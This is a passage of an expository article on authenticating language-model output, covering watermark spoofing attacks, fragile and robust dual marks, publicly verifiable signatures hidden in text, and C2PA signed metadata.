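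Another alternative is a fragile watermark. The reader measures how badly edits have damaged a known mark, and accepts the content if the damage is below a threshold. Martinian and colleagues object that if the measure ignores something that matters, an attacker can make a harmful change that counts as minor. In their own system, a poor measure makes the reconstruction less accurate but doesn't let the attacker's content through.

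For text, the theorem has the usual limitation that it allows editors to replace symbols but not to insert or delete them. An essay would also be useless if its author had to change 20% of the words. But a language model has no original text to preserve. If its output were itself an admissible codeword, the reader could in principle recover every word of it.

### What happens when someone inserts "not"?

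Both of Simmons's attacks have counterparts for text watermarks. Impersonation corresponds to spoofing from scratch, where the forger writes a new text that the detector attributes to the model. Substitution corresponds to changing the meaning of a marked text without removing its mark.

Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer that includes the sentence "The trial found that the drug is safe for children." Someone inserts "not" before "safe". If the watermark uses Aaronson's rule with a window of four tokens, the new word and the four tokens after it get random scores, and the other 196 tokens keep their original scores.

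If every choice was between two equally likely tokens, the change lowers the answer's average score from 300 to 299. Unmarked text of the same length averages 201, with a standard deviation of 14. The changed sentence means the opposite of what the model wrote, but the answer still scores almost seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this attack piggyback spoofing in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. A more robust watermark makes the attack easier, because the forger can change more words before the mark disappears.

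Spoofing from scratch is harder, because a forger who has never seen marked text succeeds no more often than the false-positive rate. A rate of one in 1,000 is high for authentication, where a 64-bit tag can limit a forger to one chance in 18 billion billion. Most forgers could read as much marked text as they liked, so the false-positive rate would not limit their success.

### One key for millions of answers

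In Simmons's theory, every authenticated message uses up some of the key, but a chatbot company may use one watermark key for millions of answers.

In the example above, an opponent with unlimited computing power could identify a 128-bit key from about 900 tokens of marked text, because on average fewer than one wrong key would give those tokens as high a score as the right key does. The classical guarantee therefore fails within the first few answers.

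A pseudorandom function restores protection against opponents with limited computing power, but it protects a watermark less well than a message authentication code. Wegman and Carter's sender numbers the messages, so each one gets a fresh pad. A detector that receives a stray paragraph has no such number and must use the preceding words as the function's input. Common phrases recur in many answers and produce the same values each time, so marked text can reveal which words the key favours after them without revealing the key itself. Researchers have already forged the marks of some schemes, according to Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*

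### Adding a fragile mark

A long window makes a watermark easier to break, and Feng and colleagues use this to detect tampering. Their method, Cocktail, puts two marks with separate keys into every token by dividing 30 tournament rounds between them. In their tests, the robust mark had a window of one token, and the fragile mark's window was all the preceding text. The software ignores differences that a reader wouldn't see, such as invisible characters and extra spaces.

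Inserting "not" spoils two of the robust mark's token scores and every later score of the fragile mark. The detector classifies a text as intact if it finds both marks, as tampered if it finds only the robust one, and as unwatermarked if the robust one is missing. In tests on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B, this method detected tampering at a rate more than 66 percentage points higher than the best single-mark method. Both methods were set to wrongly flag 1% of intact texts.

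The fragile mark and the robust mark have to share the text's entropy, so strengthening the fragile mark weakens the robust one. A harmless correction can also produce a verdict of "tampered", and the reader can't recover the original wording from that verdict. Changes near the end of a text are harder to catch because they leave most of the fragile scores intact.

### Signatures inside the text

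Cocktail's detector needs the secret keys, so anyone who can check the mark can also produce it, as with Simmons's codes. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a company accused in court of generating inappropriate text. The court can't reasonably ask that company whether the text carries its mark. The paper also points out that someone checking a medical summary may not want to send it to the company.

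Their solution is to hide a digital signature in the text:

1. The model writes a short opening in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the company's private key. It adds error correction and masks the result with a second hash, so that the bits look random.
3. The model drafts the next few words repeatedly until their hash matches the next bit or two of the masked signature. It then moves on to the following few words.
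4. A reader with the public key hashes the same pieces of text, recovers the signature, and checks it against the opening.

Where only one continuation makes sense, the software may have to write a wrong bit and leave it to the error correction.

In tests, the signature was 328 bits long, or 360 with error correction, and embedding it took about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. *ArcMark* would need a similar number, about 2,050 tokens for 328 bits, at the 0.16 bits per token it achieved with two-byte messages. A 64-bit authentication tag would take 400 tokens at that rate, but only someone with the secret key could check it.

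The signature breaks easily. Each hash depends on all the text since the opening, so changing one character corrupts the later bits. A long answer can contain several signatures, and the detector accepts the answer if any one of them survives in an unbroken passage, even if someone has inserted "not" elsewhere.

The protection against forgery is also limited. Fairoze and colleagues prove that any text the detector accepts must share with some genuine answer a passage at least as long as the signed opening. In their tests, the opening was only 16 or 32 characters long. A longer opening makes the guarantee stricter but takes up more text.

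*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) took a different approach to public detection, relying on the difficulty of working out from a published detector how to embed a mark. Its method trains separate models for embedding and detection, and Fairoze and colleagues object that methods of this kind have no formal guarantees.

### Unforgeable marks that tolerate edits

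If every altered copy of a genuine text counted as a forgery, no robust watermark could be unforgeable, so newer definitions allow some changes. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), the forger knows the public key and may request marked outputs, but succeeds only if the detector accepts something that is not a permitted variation of any of those outputs.

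The paper builds such a watermark for images by signing a numerical summary that similar pictures share, then hiding the summary and its signature in the picture. The watermark is secure only if different pictures have different summaries. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) reports that tests of several existing summary functions found pairs of pictures that looked quite different but had nearly the same summary.

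For text, Lin and colleagues replace the summary with a *property-preserving hash*. Anyone can tell from the hashes of two blocks of bits whether the blocks differ in more than a set fraction of positions, and no feasible computation can find a pair of blocks for which this test gives the wrong answer. The software signs each block's hash and hides the hash and signature in the next block. The detector recovers both, verifies the signature, and uses the hash to test whether the preceding block is close enough to the one the model wrote.

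This is secure even against a forger who has seen many marked answers, as long as the forger's computing power is limited. The forger can still make small changes, such as replacing "safe" with "fatal" in a long block, because the block stays close enough to the original to pass the test. But the detector can also use the hash to work out which bits have changed and restore the original passage, so a reader can see that the model wrote "safe". Lin and colleagues call this property *recoverability*.

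Martinian and colleagues gave much the same answer in 2005. They also sketched a public-key version, in which the author signs the reconstruction and hides the signature in the released content. Lin and colleagues' scheme applies the idea to model-generated text, where the reader can recover the model's exact words.

So far the scheme tolerates only substitutions. Inserting "not" shifts the rest of the block out of position, so the check on that block is likely to fail. If the detection key is secret, the scheme tolerates changes to a fixed fraction of each block, but if the key is public, that fraction shrinks as blocks get longer. The text must also have high entropy, and the guarantee against forgery does not cover the last block.

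In October 2026, Milis and colleagues concluded that no cryptographic watermark was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time. They suggested a compromise for ordinary statistical watermarks, in which the embedder picks one of two keys at random for each token. The company publishes one key so that anyone can look for that half of the mark, and keeps the other secret.

Someone who uses the published key to forge or remove the mark changes the public score but cannot control the private one. Suppose a 200-token text scores 300 with the public key and 200 with the private key. In untampered texts of this length, the difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 20, so a gap of 100 is strong evidence of forgery. In tests, this comparison exposed most of the forgeries made with the public detector's help. However, only the company can make the comparison, so a court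 would still have to trust the company. Each key also carries only half the signal.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata comes closest to classical authentication. When Claude creates a file of a supported type, such as a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic attaches a signed note recording that Claude made or processed it. The note follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The signature covers the file's exact contents, so checking it can reveal later changes. The check requires no secret key, and Anthropic offers a free tool for it.

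Like an authentication tag, the note is easy to remove. Converting the file, resaving it or taking a screenshot can strip it out, so a missing note is not evidence of where the file came from. According to Milis and colleagues, C2PA does not apply to plain text. Copying a sentence out of a signed file does not copy the signature. A watermark stays in the copied words, but it does not guarantee that the model wrote all of them.
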